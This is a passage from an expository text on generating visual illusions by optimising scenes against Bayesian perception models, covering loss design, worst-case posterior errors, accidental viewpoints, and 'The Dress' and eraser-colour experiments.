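Chandra and colleagues wanted posteriors that are confidently incorrect, but none of their losses measures confidence. Suppose the true value of some property is 0.2. One image produces a posterior split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, and another produces a posterior with a single narrow peak at 0.5. Both have a mean of 0.5, so a loss on the mean scores both as an error of 0.3, even though only the second is confidently incorrect.

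People looking at an ambiguous picture don't see the average either. According to *Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, the main finding of research on such pictures is that perception switches between complete interpretations rather than blending them. A viewer with the split posterior would presumably see 0.2 at some times and 0.8 at others, but never the 0.5 that the loss uses.

The posterior mean can mislead even without two separate peaks. Brainard and Freeman consider a viewer who observes that the product of two numbers, $ab$, is about 1, and who knows only that each lies between 0 and 4. This is a simplified version of colour vision, with $a$ as the light and $b$ as the surface. The posterior forms a ridge along $ab = 1$, and because the ridge is curved, the mean lies off it, at $a = b = 1.3$, where the product is 1.69. If the true values were both 1, a loss computed on the mean would count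 an error of 0.3 in the surface, even though the ridge is widest at the true values and no other neighbourhood of the same size contains more probability.

Other losses use more of the posterior. The table compares four of them on four invented posteriors, again with the truth at 0.2. The peaks are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.05, except in the last row, where it is 0.01.

| Posterior | Error of the mean | Expected squared error | Log density at the truth | Probability within 0.15 of the truth |
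|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.183 | 1.4 | 50% |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.173 | 0 | 30% |
| Narrow peak at 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.093 | −15.9 | 0.1% |
| Very narrow peak at 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.010 | −46.3 | 100% |

Expected squared error is worse for this purpose than the squared error of the mean. It averages over every sample, which adds the variance of the posterior to the squared error of the mean, so maximising it favours a split posterior over a confident mistake. It would be suitable for designing ambiguous figures.

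Minimising the log density at the truth ranks the narrow peak at 0.5 well ahead of the split posterior. But the very narrow peak at 0.3 ranks higher still because the model is more certain of it, even though the error is only a third as large.

This loss does have an instructive form when the density is that of the whole scene. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(s^* \mid x) = \log p(x \mid s^*) + \log p(s^*) - \log p(x)$$

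The image is an exact rendering of $s^*$, so with Gaussian pixel noise of fixed width the first term on the right is the same for every scene. The optimiser can lower the density only by choosing a scene that the prior makes less likely or an image that the model finds more likely. The ideal result is a rare scene that makes a common image. The last term comes from the denominator of Bayes' rule, but the search needs only its gradient, which an average over posterior samples supplies:

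$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid x}\big[\nabla_x \log p(x \mid s)\big]$$

The last column of the table adapts an idea from Brainard and Freeman, who asked how a viewer should pick a single estimate from a posterior. Their "loss" is the viewer's penalty for being wrong, whereas the designer's loss is a score for the picture. They argue that in perception an approximately correct answer is usually good enough and that all large errors are about equally bad. Someone catching a ball can tolerate a small error in its speed, but once the error is big enough to drop the ball, its exact size is irrelevant. Brainard and Freeman therefore pick the estimate with the most probability in its neighbourhood. The designer of an illusion can instead minimise the probability near the truth. Of the four losses, only this one ranks the narrow peak at 0.5 first. The designer has to choose the tolerance,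 and the hard cutoff at 0.15 must be smoothed before gradient descent can use it. A posterior split between 0.5 and 0.8 would also score well, since both answers are wrong.

The designer can exclude that case too by specifying the entire posterior. Arce and colleagues' second kind of attack does this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the attacker's chosen distribution to the model's. KL divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. In one example, a winery misreports its measurements to a rating agency. The target distribution has twice the mean quality and four times the variance of the prediction from honest measurements. With $\epsilon = 0.7$, the model's probability that the wine scores above 7.5 rises from almost zero to more than 0.9.

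In this direction, the KL divergence penalises ambiguity only lightly. A posterior with half its probability in exactly the desired shape and the other half entirely elsewhere has a divergence of only $\log 2$, about 0.69. Minimising the divergence to zero would remove the second half, but a search that stops early might not.

Confidence also seems harder to produce than uncertainty. Arce and colleagues attacked a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits and represents uncertainty about its weights. They found it easier to lower the network's confidence on real digits than to raise its confidence on images of letters, which it had never been trained on. That network is very different from a program that contains a renderer, but if the same holds for scenes, a loss that doesn't account for confidence will often lead to ambiguous images, because those are easier to produce.

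The face loss has a similar weakness. If one of the two light directions leaves the face nearly black, that image contains little information about the expression, so the model's estimate stays close to the prior mean, which is zero for every expression parameter. If the true expression is far from zero and the model infers it correctly under the other light, $d$ is large. The inequality holds and one estimate is wrong, but only because the image was too dark to show the expression. Checking the spread of the samples after the search would detect this.

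### Terms that rule out bad solutions

The colour loss has one additional term that encourages the two eraser colours to differ, which Chandra and colleagues say makes the results more visually interesting. Without it, the loss is just a sum of two distances, and the search can end with a tray of identical erasers. This is because both kinds of eraser are under the same light, so a colour that fools the model on one will tend to fool it on the other.

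Animation needed more of these terms. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), Chandra, Li and colleagues replaced the viewer who infers a scene with one who infers characters' goals from their movements. Their main example is a kitchen in which a strong robot can push a weak cube of cheese towards a pink or a green tile. To depict a helpful robot, they look for the script $\sigma$ that maximises

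$$f_\text{help}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{robot is helping} \mid \text{animation up to time } t)$$

This is a score to maximise, so its sign is the opposite of a loss. It uses a posterior probability rather than a mean, so it already includes confidence. For a plot twist, the sum increases with the posterior probability that the robot is helping in the first half and that it is hindering in the second.

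Such a score alone can reward bad animations. The audience model came from earlier research with hand-designed stories in which every character acted sensibly, and it could not classify a character's movement as random. An optimiser could have produced erratic behaviour that the model would still interpret as pursuit of some goal. The animation researchers therefore added the hypothesis that a character picks its actions at random, and rewarded scripts in which the model infers that both characters are rational.

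A second term penalises scripts in which the cheese is too lucky or too unlucky. Each of the cheese's attempts to move has a 60% chance of success, but the optimiser chooses which attempts succeed. It could make the cheese fail ten times in a row, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000 tries and would seem contrived to an audience. The penalty is $-(\hat p - 0.6)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of attempts in the script that succeed. The order of successes and failures doesn't affect it, so six successes followed by four failures incur no penalty.

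The third term appears in a score for stories in which the robot's fortunes rise, fall and rise again:

$$f_\text{arc}(\sigma) = \sum_t \sin\!\left(\frac{3\pi t}{T}\right)\mathbb{E}[V_t] \;-\; 0.1\, D_\text{KL}\big(H_{1:t-1} \,\|\, H_{1:t}\big)$$

$V_t$ is how well the robot can expect to do from its position at time $t$, given its goal, and $H_{1:t}$ is the audience's belief about the characters' goals at that point. Without the KL term, the optimiser could change the robot's fortunes by making it appear to want something else. For example, a robot standing on the green tile is doing well if it wants green and badly if it wants pink. The term penalises each change in the audience's belief about the goals, so the optimiser has to change the robot's fortunes through events.

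The researchers also changed the audience model. After every turn, it assumes a one in 100,000 chance that all the hidden goals have been reset. Otherwise, a script could establish early that the robot was hostile and then leave it standing still, while a real audience would begin to wonder whether it was still hostile. With the reset, old evidence counts for less, so the optimiser has to keep supplying new evidence.

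Holding the true value fixed can be simpler than adding terms to the loss. In another of their animations, a hopping lamp pulls a box up a hill and pretends that the box is heavy. The box's real weight stays at 0.1 while the optimiser maximises the model's confidence that it is 0.5. Because the weight can't change, a matching score is enough to produce a deception.

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, offer evidence that real viewers need such limits. They optimised a robot's movements to make its intention clear to an observer, which often means exaggerating them, and restricted how far the motion could depart from what the observer would expect. Optimising the motion helped people understand the robot within that limit, but beyond it the motion confused them and made them less confident about the robot's intention.

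Human viewers may also notice that a scene is staged. Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Action understanding with presentational goals*, found that people watching a character infer both what it is trying to do and how it is trying to appear. The kitchen's audience model has no hypotheses about how a character is trying to appear, so a script could satisfy every term of the loss above and still look staged to people.

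For still images, the natural plausibility term is the prior probability of the true scene. Its weight must be small, because an illusion depends on the true scene being less likely than the model's answer. A heavy penalty on unlikely scenes would remove the illusions as well as implausible scenes, such as those with giant furniture.

### Local optima and restarts

Gradient descent finds a scene that small changes can't improve, but that scene may be far from the best one. This is especially likely when the loss rewards distance from the truth, because the search then enlarges whatever small error the model makes at the start, whether an overestimate or an underestimate. Two searches that begin at almost the same point can therefore end with opposite illusions.

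The standard remedy is to start many times from random scenes. Chandra and colleagues ran the colour search from 30 starting points, most of which led to one of three types of illusion. They ran the face search from 100 and found about a tenth of the results compelling. At that rate, 22 starts give a 90% chance of at least one compelling face. Several distinct local optima are useful to an illusionist because each is a different picture. The kitchen animations began from 500 random arrangements, and the program then built each script one move at a time, always taking the best next move. This failed for flashbacks, where an early scene has to change the meaning of a later one and the benefit of a move may not appear until the end, so the researchers had the program keep the 100 best partial scripts at each step instead of only one.

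Restarting the search more times can't fix a faulty loss. If giant tables score best, a more thorough search will find them more reliably, so someone has to look at the results. Chandra and colleagues judged the face results by eye.

Restarts also help when the model's own inference gets stuck. Brainard and Freeman had this problem when they tested their colour estimator, which searches numerically for the best explanation of an image. They started the search from several random points. Because they had simulated the scenes, they could also check whether the estimator's answer scored better than the true light by the estimator's own criterion. They discarded the few results that didn't, because the search had missed a better answer.

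## How the prior decides which scenes fool the model

A rare scene that produces the same image as a common one will fool a model even if the model's prior matches the world exactly. An ideal observer's guesses are best only on average, so they can still be very wrong for a few scenes, and the designer of an illusion can choose one of those scenes.

Statisticians check whether a model's posterior is calibrated by drawing scenes from its prior, generating data from them and comparing each true value with the posterior. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that divides each error by the posterior standard deviation. If the posterior is exact, the results have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over many draws. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that this holds only on average over the prior, not for any single value of the unknown.

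### A bright light on a dark surface

Image brightness is light times reflectance, and logarithms turn this product into a sum:

$$y = l + r$$

Here $y$ is the image brightness, $l$ the light and $r$ the surface reflectance, all as natural logarithms measured from their typical values. Suppose that the model receives $y$ without noise and that its priors for $l$ and $r$ are bell curves centred on zero, the typical value, with standard deviations $\sigma_l$ and $\sigma_r$.

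Once the model knows $y$, any guess about $r$ fixes the light at $y - r$. The posterior is

$$p(r \mid y) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma_r^2} - \frac{(y-r)^2}{2\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

This has the same form as the thermometer's posterior, with light in place of measurement noise. Setting the slope of the exponent to zero gives the inferred reflectance, and the coefficient of $r^2$ gives the posterior standard deviation $\tau$:

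$$\hat r = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_l^2+\sigma_r^2}\,y, \qquad \tau = \frac{\sigma_l\,\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_l^2+\sigma_r^2}}$$

If $\sigma_l = 0.3$ and $\sigma_r = 1$, light varies less than surfaces do under the model's prior. Then $\hat r \approx 0.92\,y$ and $\tau \approx 0.29$. When a patch is unusually bright or dark, the model attributes 92% of the difference to the surface and 8% to the light.

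Now let the true scene be $l = +1$, $r = -1$. The light is 2.7 times as strong as usual, and the surface reflects 37% as much as a typical one. The two deviations cancel, so $y = 0$ and the model infers $r = 0$, a typical surface. Its error of 1 is about 3.5 posterior standard deviations ($1/0.287$).

*A model of lightness perception guided by probabilistic assumptions about lighting* (Murray, 2020) assumes that reflectances mostly lie between 3% and 90%. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 16%, so the surface in the example reflects about 6% of the light. The model therefore mistakes a nearly black surface for a mid-grey one.

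Murray also assumes that light varies much more than reflectance, which is the reverse of the numbers here. Swapping the two standard deviations doesn't change the result for this scene, because $y$ is still zero and the formula for $\tau$ is symmetric. After the swap, though, the dark surface is rare instead of the bright light.

The swap does matter when a second surface comes into view. *A cortical edge-integration model of object-based lightness computation* describes a demonstration by Gelb in which a charcoal-coloured paper alone in a spotlight looks white. When someone adds a grey paper to the spotlight, the grey one looks white and the charcoal one darkens. In the two-variable model, a second surface of typical reflectance under the same light has $y = 1$. With the original numbers, adding this surface moves the model's estimate for the dark surface only from 0 to −0.08. With the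 numbers swapped, the estimate moves to −0.48, about halfway to the truth, and the model overestimates the reflectance of the second surface. This is much closer to what Gelb's viewers saw, which favours Murray's assumption.

### The largest possible error

How wrong can the model be about a scene that its prior considers only moderately unlikely? Define the prior distance $c$ of a scene by

$$c^2 = \left(\frac{l}{\sigma_l}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{r}{\sigma_r}\right)^2$$

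All scenes at the same distance have the same prior density. Write $u = l/\sigma_l$ and $v = r/\sigma_r$, and let $S = \sqrt{\sigma_l^2+\sigma_r^2}$, which is the standard deviation of image brightness. Substituting $y = l + r$ into the error $e = r - \hat r$ gives

$$\frac{e}{\tau} = \frac{\sigma_l v - \sigma_r u}{S}, \qquad \frac{y}{S} = \frac{\sigma_l u + \sigma_r v}{S}$$

When these are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

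$$\left(\frac{e}{\tau}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{y}{S}\right)^2 = u^2 + v^2 = c^2$$

A scene's distance from the prior mean shows up as an unusual image or as an error in the model's estimate. The error can't exceed $c$ posterior standard deviations, and it reaches that limit only when the light and the surface deviate by equal and opposite amounts, giving $y = 0$, which is also the most common image. In the example, $c^2 = 11.1 + 1 = 12.1$ and the error reaches the limit of $c \approx 3.5$, so no other scene at the same prior distance would fool the model more.

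The bound also holds beyond two variables. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) proves it for Gaussian processes, which are bell-curve priors over whole curves. The model sees a curve's height at a few points and estimates it elsewhere, and its error is at most the curve's prior distance times the posterior standard deviation. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) points out that the posterior variance is therefore both the average squared error over the prior and the worst squared error among curves within a prior distance of 1.

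Extra parameters help the designer. If a scene has 100 independent parameters with bell-curve priors, $c^2$ averages 100, so an ordinary random scene lies at a distance of about 10. Its deviations are spread over many directions, so the error in any one property is typically about one posterior standard deviation. A designer can put the same distance entirely into the one combination of parameters that the image doesn't reveal. If the renderer is linear, the error is then 10 posterior standard deviations, but the scene has the same prior density as an ordinary one, so a penalty on true scenes with low prior density would not exclude it.

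### No warning from the model

The formula for $\tau$ doesn't contain the image $y$, so the model reports the same uncertainty, ±0.29, for the nearly black surface as for every other image. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* notes that the uncertainty of a basic Gaussian process likewise doesn't depend on the observed values, and concludes that the stated intervals can't be trusted unless the truth is a draw from the prior. A scene chosen by an optimiser isn't such a draw. Checking for unusual images wouldn't help either, since no image is less unusual under the model than $y = 0$.

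Testing on random scenes would probably miss the problem. Errors of 3.5 posterior standard deviations or more occur in about one random scene in 2,000, so a test with 1,000 scenes would probably contain none. If one turned up, it would count as evidence that the model is well calibrated, because normally distributed errors should be that large about that often.

Cai and colleagues test posteriors and also correct overconfident ones by stretching them. When they deliberately made a simple model's posterior three times too narrow, their method found a stretch factor of 3.08. The right factor for an exact posterior is 1, so the correction would not change the two-variable model.

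Calibration is a weak requirement. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a model that ignores its data and always returns the prior passes the usual calibration tests perfectly. That model would also estimate $r = 0$ for the bright light on the dark surface, but with an uncertainty of ±1, so it would be off by only one standard deviation. The model that uses the image is more accurate on average, but it is also more certain of its wrong estimate for this scene.

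*Bayesian Workflow* recommends making up data that cause a method to give bad answers, to better understand the method. Gradient descent on a scene generates such data automatically.

### Noise, nonlinear renderers and several peaks

Noise weakens the effect by making the model less sure. If the model allows for noise in $y$ with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the example falls from 3.5 posterior standard deviations to 3.3, and with noise of 1 it falls to 1.4. The worst scene at a given distance also shifts slightly, so the two deviations no longer cancel exactly. *Posterior Contraction Rates for Matérn Gaussian Processes on Riemannian Manifolds* (2023) gives the corresponding result for Gaussian processes with noise: the posterior variance equals the largest squared error within a prior distance of 1, averaged over the noise. Noise offers little protection in a picture, though,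 because it averages out across pixels. If each pixel has independent noise of 0.1, the average over a 100-pixel surface has noise of only 0.01.

When the renderer is nonlinear, the relation between error and image is no longer simple. Fog or a reflection in a window, for example, adds light to the whole image, and taking the logarithm of "light times reflectance, plus a veil" doesn't give a simple sum. Cancellation is still possible, but the posterior's width now depends on the image, so the designer has to avoid images that leave the model uncertain.

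*Perception of a Black Room Seen Through a Veiling Luminance* (Gilchrist and Langer, 2020) describes such a scene for people. Gilchrist and Langer painted a miniature room and everything in it matte black, then used a sheet of glass to reflect an even veil of light over the view. Black rooms have higher contrast than white ones because their walls reflect little light into the shadows. The veil cut the range of brightness in the black room from about 30:1 to about 2:1, and the 15 people who viewed it matched the room to an average of 9.0 on the Munsell scale, where 10 is white. None of them noticed the veil. A separate group who saw the room without the veil matched it to 6.2, a middle grey.

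This case doesn't exactly match the two-variable example. A veil adds the same amount of light everywhere, but the light bouncing around a white room is uneven, so the image of the veiled black room differed slightly from that of a white one. An exact Bayesian model with an accurate renderer could have used this difference to tell the rooms apart, but people evidently did not.

Several peaks in the posterior allow much larger errors. Suppose the posterior for an image has two very narrow peaks a distance $D$ apart, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. Its standard deviation is about $0.1D$. If the designer builds the unlikely scene, the posterior mean misses it by $0.99D$, or almost 10 standard deviations. An error that large would practically never happen with a single bell curve, but here it happens for one in every 100 scenes that produce the image. *Bayesian Workflow* cautions that when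 a posterior has several peaks, comparing it with a single true value can't show whether the inference algorithm worked.

### Accidental viewpoints

Two rods at different distances can seem to touch at their ends if the viewer's position hides the gap between them, but only a narrow range of positions does this. In vision research, the *generic viewpoint assumption* is that the viewer is not in such a special position.

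Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rods are joined in 1% of scenes and that joined rods look joined from every direction. Separate rods look joined from only 0.2 of 360 degrees, or one camera angle in 1,800. Given an image in which the rods seem to touch, the model uses Bayes' rule to compare $0.01 \times 1$ with $0.99 \times 1/1800 \approx 0.00055$, and assigns a 95% probability to the rods being joined. A designer can therefore fool the model by using separate rods and placing the camera within that 0.2-degree range.

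The true explanation of this scene loses because so few of its neighbours would produce the same image. The scene itself is ordinary. Its rods are separate, as they are in 99% of scenes, and its camera angle is as probable as any other, so the scene would not stand out by its prior distance $c$.

Freeman (1993), in *The Generic Viewpoint Assumption in a Framework for Visual Perception*, turned this into a formula. Earlier vision programs had usually made a yes-or-no decision, rejecting any interpretation that needed a special viewpoint. Freeman separated the quantity that the viewer wants to know, such as a shape $\beta$, from "generic" variables $x$ whose exact values don't matter, such as the direction of the light. Adding up the probability over all values of $x$ gives, when the noise is low,

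$$p(\beta \mid \text{image}) \;\propto\; (\text{fit to the image}) \times p(\beta) \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{\det C}}$$

With a single generic variable and a perfect fit, $\sqrt{\det C}$ is how fast the image changes as $x$ changes. If one interpretation's image changes ten times as fast as another's, that interpretation matches the observation over a range of $x$ one tenth as wide and gets one tenth of the probability.

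Freeman's main example is a shaded picture that people see either as a bump lit from the left or as a dimple lit from the right. Other shapes explain the picture equally well, but their ridges have to line up with the light. Freeman gave five candidate shapes equal prior probabilities. The bump and the dimple came out equally likely, and the other three were 0.23 to 0.30 times as likely.

Another of Freeman's examples could be used to design an adversarial scene. An almost flat surface under grazing light fits a picture better than a more deeply shaped one, with fit scores of 0.98 and 0.61. But the flat surface and its light have to be positioned precisely, so the third factor is 0.02 for the flat surface and 4.1 for the deeper one. The products are 0.02 and 2.5. If a designer built the flat surface, the model would assign odds of more than 100 to 1 in favor of the deeper one.

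A program that looked only for the best combination of shape and light would choose the flat surface, which is correct for the designer's scene but wrong for the many ordinary ones. Chandra and colleagues' models behave like Freeman's formula without containing it, because their samplers visit each explanation in proportion to all the scenes that support it, not just the best scene.

The same reasoning applies to objects that cover one another. *Group invariance principles for causal generative models* (2017) gives the example of a red triangle in front of a yellow square. A yellow shape cut to follow the triangle's outline could produce an identical picture, but turning it slightly would spoil the match. If objects have random orientations that don't depend on their shapes, such a coincidence is very unlikely. Photographs of "levitating" people depend on a similar coincidence. *Computer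 Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* attributes them to dark regions that happen to line up as a shadow would if the person were floating.

### Wider and narrower priors

A modeller might try to prevent such errors by choosing a different prior. The table shows the effect in the light-and-reflectance model when the light's true standard deviation is 0.3 but the model's prior uses another value. Reflectance keeps its standard deviation of 1. "Odd light" is $l = +1$ on a typical surface, and the last column is the designed scene, $l = +1$, $r = -1$.

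| Assumed spread of light | Typical error in everyday scenes | 95% intervals containing the truth | Error in odd light | Designed scene: error in posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 49% | 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 95% | 0.92 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 99% | 0.50 | 1.4 |

Narrowing the model's prior on lighting from 1 to 0.3 almost halves its error in everyday light but almost doubles its error in unusual light. Narrowing the prior to 0.1 does not improve accuracy, and half of the model's intervals then fail to contain the true value. The scenes that mislead people will also depend on how much each viewer expects light to vary.

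Similar results hold when the model reconstructs an entire function from indirect, noisy data. Here, a prior is too narrow if it favors functions smoother than the true one. *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors* (2011) shows that with such a prior, the proportion of intervals containing the truth can fall to zero as the data accumulate, while a prior that is too rough gives conservative intervals. *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for a related problem and calls the results of oversmoothing "disastrous".

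Wide priors cause a different problem by giving too much probability to absurd scenes. *Bayesian Workflow* mentions a model of air pollution whose prior was so wide that some of its simulated air was denser than a black hole.

Since $y = 0$ in the designed scene, every version of the model infers $r = 0$ and is wrong by 1. Widening the prior leaves this error unchanged and only makes the model less certain of its answer. To get an error of 3.5 posterior standard deviations from the model with the widest prior, the designer would need light about 12 times as strong as usual on a surface with about a twelfth of the usual reflectance. If the usual reflectance is 16%, the surface would have a reflectance of 1.4%, which is below the range in which Murray expects to find most surfaces.

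## Coloured objects under misleading light

Chandra and colleagues' first demonstration concerns pictures like "The Dress", a photograph Cecilia Bleasdale took in an English shop in February 2015. The dress is blue and black, but its pixels in the overexposed photograph are blue and brown. Many people see a white dress with gold lace.

For *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph* (2015), Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway asked 1,401 people to describe the dress in their own words; 57% called it blue and black, 30% white and gold, and 11% blue and brown. For *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation* (2017), Wallisch surveyed 13,417 people in two runs and got nearly the reverse. In the first, 59% said they had originally seen white and gold and 27% black and blue. Picture size may explain part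 of the gap. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues showed the photograph at 36% of its original size in their main experiment and found that larger versions produced more reports of white and gold.

### Assumptions about the light

The usual explanation relies on colour constancy, the ability to see an object as the same colour under different lights. This requires the visual system to discount the colour of the light, and the photograph contains conflicting cues about that colour. People who assume the dress is in bluish shade discount the blue and see white and gold, while those who assume it is under a warm lamp discount the yellow and see blue and black. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues proposed that people differ because they have different priors about lighting.

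Wallisch's survey supports a link between the lighting people assumed and the colours they reported. People who believed that the dress was in shadow were more likely to report white and gold than people who didn't, by about 20 percentage points in the first run and 40 in the second. Wallisch also asked whether respondents were early risers or night owls, reasoning that early risers have seen more bluish daylight and night owls more yellowish lamplight. As predicted, early risers reported white and gold more often. But the respondents were recalling their first impression, and some of them found the survey at the end of popular articles about the dress, where they may have read the theory.

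Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, tested 31 people in a dark booth. Each adjusted a disc on a screen to match the dress, and later the light they thought was falling on it. The bluer the light they chose, the yellower they made the dress. The correlation was −0.39, or −0.72 without outliers. Witzel and colleagues prefer the second figure because some participants may have matched the light in the background by mistake. With 31 people, the first figure has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to −0.65. In *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, observers adjusted a sphere inside the photograph until it looked like a white ball in that scene. When the sphere was in the foreground, people who saw the dress as white made the sphere bluer than people who saw the dress as blue.

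These correlations don't establish which comes first, since people might instead infer the light from the colour they see on the dress, as Witzel and Toscani (2020) point out in *How to make a #theDress*. Experiments that change the apparent lighting are more informative. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues pasted the dress into scenes with clear lighting, and most of 1,127 people saw the colours that the lighting predicted. Witzel and colleagues objected that contrast with the surroundings could produce this result, so they made two scenes in which local contrast worked against the lighting. People still saw the colours that fitted the lighting, and they tended to see the same colours in the original photograph afterwards, though this experiment had only 20 participants.

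It is less clear whether a person's assumption about the light is a lasting trait. If it is, someone who generally expects bluish light should see a slightly bluish disc as grey. Witzel and colleagues asked 31 participants to adjust a plain disc until it looked grey, and the settings didn't predict the colours they saw in the dress ($r = -0.02$). They concluded that people differ in how they interpret this particular photograph. A sample this small can't rule out a correlation of up to about 0.37 in strength, though, and Wallisch's results for early risers and night owls suggest that experience has some effect. Researchers have also linked how people see the dress to physical differences between their eyes, and *Explaining #theShoe based on the optimal color hypothesis* lists pupil size and the density of pigment in the retina among the candidates.

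### The eraser model

For their own illusions, Chandra and colleagues wrote a program that generates scenes with erasers of two colours under a single light. The full list of its priors is short.

| Unknown | Prior |
|---|---|
| Colour temperature of the light | Bell curve with mean 6,500 K and standard deviation 1,000 K |
| Brightness of the light | Uniform from 0 to 2 |
| Red, green and blue of each eraser colour | Each uniform from 0 to 1 |

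Colour temperature describes how warm or cool a light looks. Light looks orange at low values and bluish at high ones, and 6,500 K is close to daylight. The erasers and the camera have fixed positions. The program renders the scene and allows for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each pixel.

Chandra and colleagues give three reasons for using wedge-shaped pencil erasers. Erasers are matte, so they have no shiny highlights that would reveal the colour of the light. Their shape makes them easy to recognise. They also come in many colours, which justifies a uniform prior. A banana would be a worse choice because people know what colour it should be.

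The eraser program resembles the model in Brainard and Freeman's *Bayesian color constancy*, which also has a prior over lights and surfaces that makes daylight more likely than bright green light. But the program reports the posterior mean, while their model reports the estimate with the most probability in its neighbourhood.

The eraser model can mistake a grey eraser under warm light for a tan one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the eraser has a reflectance of 0.6 in all three channels and the light is (1.0, 0.8, 0.5). The image value is their product, (0.6, 0.48, 0.3), which a tan eraser would also produce in white light. The prior pulls the model's estimate of the light towards 6,500 K, so the model attributes the remaining tint to the eraser.

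Under the model's prior, only about one scene in 14,000 has light as warm as an ordinary incandescent bulb's, or warmer. Such a bulb has a colour temperature of about 2,700 K, which is 3.8 standard deviations below the mean. Many people spend every evening in this light, so their assumptions could easily differ from the model's. Chandra and colleagues were counting on differences of this kind to make viewers disagree.

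The model can also be wrong about how light or dark the erasers are. Suppose that the light is known to be neutral and has brightness $b$, and ignore shading. An image value $v$ then implies a reflectance of $v/b$. In brighter light, a small change in reflectance makes a larger difference to the image, so the range of reflectances that fit the noisy image shrinks in proportion to $1/b$. Two colours with three channels each contribute six such factors:

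$$p(b \mid \text{image}) \;\propto\; b^{-6}, \qquad b \ge v_{\max}$$

Here $v_{\max}$ is the largest of the six image values, and $b$ can't be smaller than $v_{\max}$ because no reflectance exceeds 1. This posterior strongly favours dim light. Averaging $v_{\max}/b$ over it gives 5/6, so the model infers a reflectance of about 0.83 for the strongest channel, whatever its true value. If the true value is 0.2, the model mistakes dark erasers in bright light for pale ones in dim light. Gelb's viewers made much the same mistake when they saw a charcoal paper, alone in a spotlight, as white. The model's preference for pale erasers follows from the uniform priors, not from an explicit rule in the program.

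This error multiplies all three channels by the same factor, so it leaves the hue unchanged. A dark red eraser becomes a light red one. To change the hue, as in "The Dress", a scene has to mislead the model about the colour of the light.

### Testing the erasers on people

Most of the 30 searches ended in one of three classes of illusion, and Chandra and colleagues hand-picked two representative images from each class. They recruited 60 people who didn't know the purpose of the study and showed each of them all six images in random order. After every three images, participants saw a control, a randomly chosen image with a poor score on the loss.

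For each image, participants used colour pickers to set the colours of the two kinds of erasers. A second display showed the erasers in the chosen colours under neutral light and updated as participants worked. This made clear that the task was to report the colour of the erasers, not of the pixels. Participants also rated their confidence in each colour on a slider from "just guessing" to "very confident".

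Chandra and colleagues couldn't control participants' screens in an online study, but they told participants to turn off blue-light filters and ran the study during the day in the continental United States. They excluded everyone who failed an attention check, such as a question about what the sliders measured. This left 35 of the 60 participants.

Participants reported tightly clustered colours for the controls, with slight variation in saturation, but their answers for the illusions varied widely in hue. A few participants swapped the two colours, and Chandra and colleagues left those answers uncorrected. Swaps add more spread when the two colours look very different, and the search had a term that encouraged different colours, so the swaps could slightly exaggerate the difference in spread between the illusions and the controls.

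The study therefore provides some evidence that a program can design pictures whose colours people disagree about. Participants could set any colour they liked, so a short list of options didn't force them to disagree. The researchers chose the six images before testing them, so they couldn't have kept only those that happened to divide participants. They may still have favoured images that looked striking to them, and the results don't show what proportion of the program's images would divide people.

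Chandra and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference and no numerical measure of the spread, so they base their conclusion on plots of the answers. With 35 people, the study is also too small to measure what share of viewers see each colour. If 30% of them saw an eraser as blue, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

### Did people see what the model inferred?

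Wide disagreement among participants doesn't show that the model's mistakes transferred to them. An image in dim or strongly tinted light may be hard to judge, so people guess, and their answers could vary widely without anyone making the model's mistake. If all 35 participants had seen exactly the wrong colours that the model inferred, the evidence for transfer would have been much stronger, even though their answers would have been as tightly clustered as for the controls.

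The confidence ratings are some evidence that participants weren't guessing. Chandra and colleagues show examples of conflicting answers from participants who rated their confidence at 7 out of 10 or higher for both colours. But they selected these examples by hand to represent the main ways of seeing each image, and they don't report average confidence for the illusions or the controls. In *#TheDress*, Lafer-Sousa and Conway (2017) used clustering algorithms on people's colour matches for "The Dress" to show that the answers fall into distinct categories. A similar analysis of the erasers would be more convincing than selected examples.

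If Chandra and colleagues are right about why viewers disagree, each answer should be close to either the model's colours or the true ones, depending on the viewer's prior. Both sets are known for every image, so it would be easy to measure how close each answer is to them. The published results don't include this comparison. The study also didn't measure viewers' priors, for example by asking what kind of light was falling on the erasers.

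The existing answers might still reveal something about priors. Both kinds of erasers are under the same light, so a participant who assumes a warmer light should see both as bluer. The six numbers that describe each participant's two colours should therefore vary together across participants. Witzel and colleagues found this pattern for "The Dress", where a single dimension accounted for 62% of the variation in the six numbers. If participants were guessing about the erasers, we would not expect the two colours to vary together.

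Each participant also saw all six illusions. If people have stable priors about light, someone who reports the model's colours for one image should tend to report them for the others. If their assumptions about light are instead specific to each picture, as Witzel and colleagues believe they are for "The Dress", this tendency could be weak even though every answer depends on such an assumption.

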